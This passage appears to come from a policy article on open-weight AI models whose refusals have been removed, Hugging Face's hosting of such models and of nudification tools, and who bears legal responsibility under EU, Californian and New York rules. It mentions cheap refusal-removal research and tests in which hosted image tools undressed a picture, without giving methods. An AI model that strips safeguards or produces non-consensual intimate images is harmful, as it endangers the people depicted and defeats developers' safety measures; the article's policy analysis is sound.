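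Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's guardrails themselves, but he thinks it makes a difference when a large website makes the result available to everyone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the removal program in the Financial Times test, told Stokel-Walker that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". Arditi, whose research showed how to suppress refusals, is torn about whether sites should host these models.

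Hugging Face also seems to have trouble enforcing clearer rules, such as its ban on sexual content made without the subject's consent. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* identified one user who offered more than a dozen files for making fake nude pictures of people in and around politics. Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after earlier press investigations, but most of the accounts that had posted them still appeared to exist.

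Some of these tools run on Hugging Face's own servers, through a service called Spaces. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, asked nine of the most popular image editors there to undress an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven did so. Only 3% of the Spaces it examined checked the pictures they produced, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Hugging Face has much more control over Spaces than over files people download, because it could filter requests and outputs, like any provider of a hosted model, and shut down a tool for every user at once.

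The law gives hosts only limited reasons to do more. Sharing sexual images of someone without their consent is illegal in the United States and Britain, but in June neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing tools for making them, though Britain had passed one. In the EU, a ban on AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate images or child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026, the National Law Review reports. That ban is too recent to show how regulators will treat a website that only stores the files. None of these measures covers a text model just because it no longer refuses requests.

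Removing a model from Hugging Face makes it harder to find and takes away free storage and a convenient way to load it into other software. People can still share the files over BitTorrent, as they did with LLaMA. But a model remains available there only while at least one person with a complete copy stays connected, so popular models are likely to survive, while obscure ones may disappear.

### Who is responsible for an altered model?

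In the EU, someone who alters a model can become its legal provider and take on some of a developer's duties if the alteration involves enough training. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the usual threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. If cost is roughly proportional to computation, someone altering a model that cost $78 million to train would have to spend about $26 million to reach the threshold, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed a model's refusals for less than $5.

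The threshold makes sense for ordinary users, since a hospital that adapts a model to its own records shouldn't have to write a safety report for the whole model. But the threshold is based on the effort that goes into a change, and removing a model's refusals takes very little effort. Someone who makes a model far more dangerous can therefore have fewer duties than a company that spends millions on slightly improving a model's French.

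California's and New York's laws have the same effect for a different reason. Their duties apply to someone who has used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, which no hobbyist can afford. A company that sold access to a stripped model would also be exempt unless it met that threshold.

The original developer may still be held responsible for the altered version. Under SB 53, it has to consider how releasing a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and it can't make misleading statements about that risk. New York's act lets a large developer argue that another person was responsible for the harm. That argument may not succeed, and a developer that published the weights without considering how easily people could remove the refusals would be in a weaker position than one that had tested this.

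Developers can also enforce their licences. Amazon, for instance, could demand that someone stop distributing a version of Ergo that breaks its acceptable use policy. Amazon would first have to identify that person, and many uploaders use pseudonyms. Some developers choose licences with few or no limits on use, which leaves them little to enforce.

Ordinary criminal laws apply to people who use a stripped model to commit a crime. Trump's order of 2 June tells the attorney general to prioritize cases of people using AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Those laws apply whether the model was hosted, stolen or downloaded, even if nobody can recall the weights. But they mostly take effect after the damage is done, and someone running a model at home leaves no record with a provider that investigators could trace.
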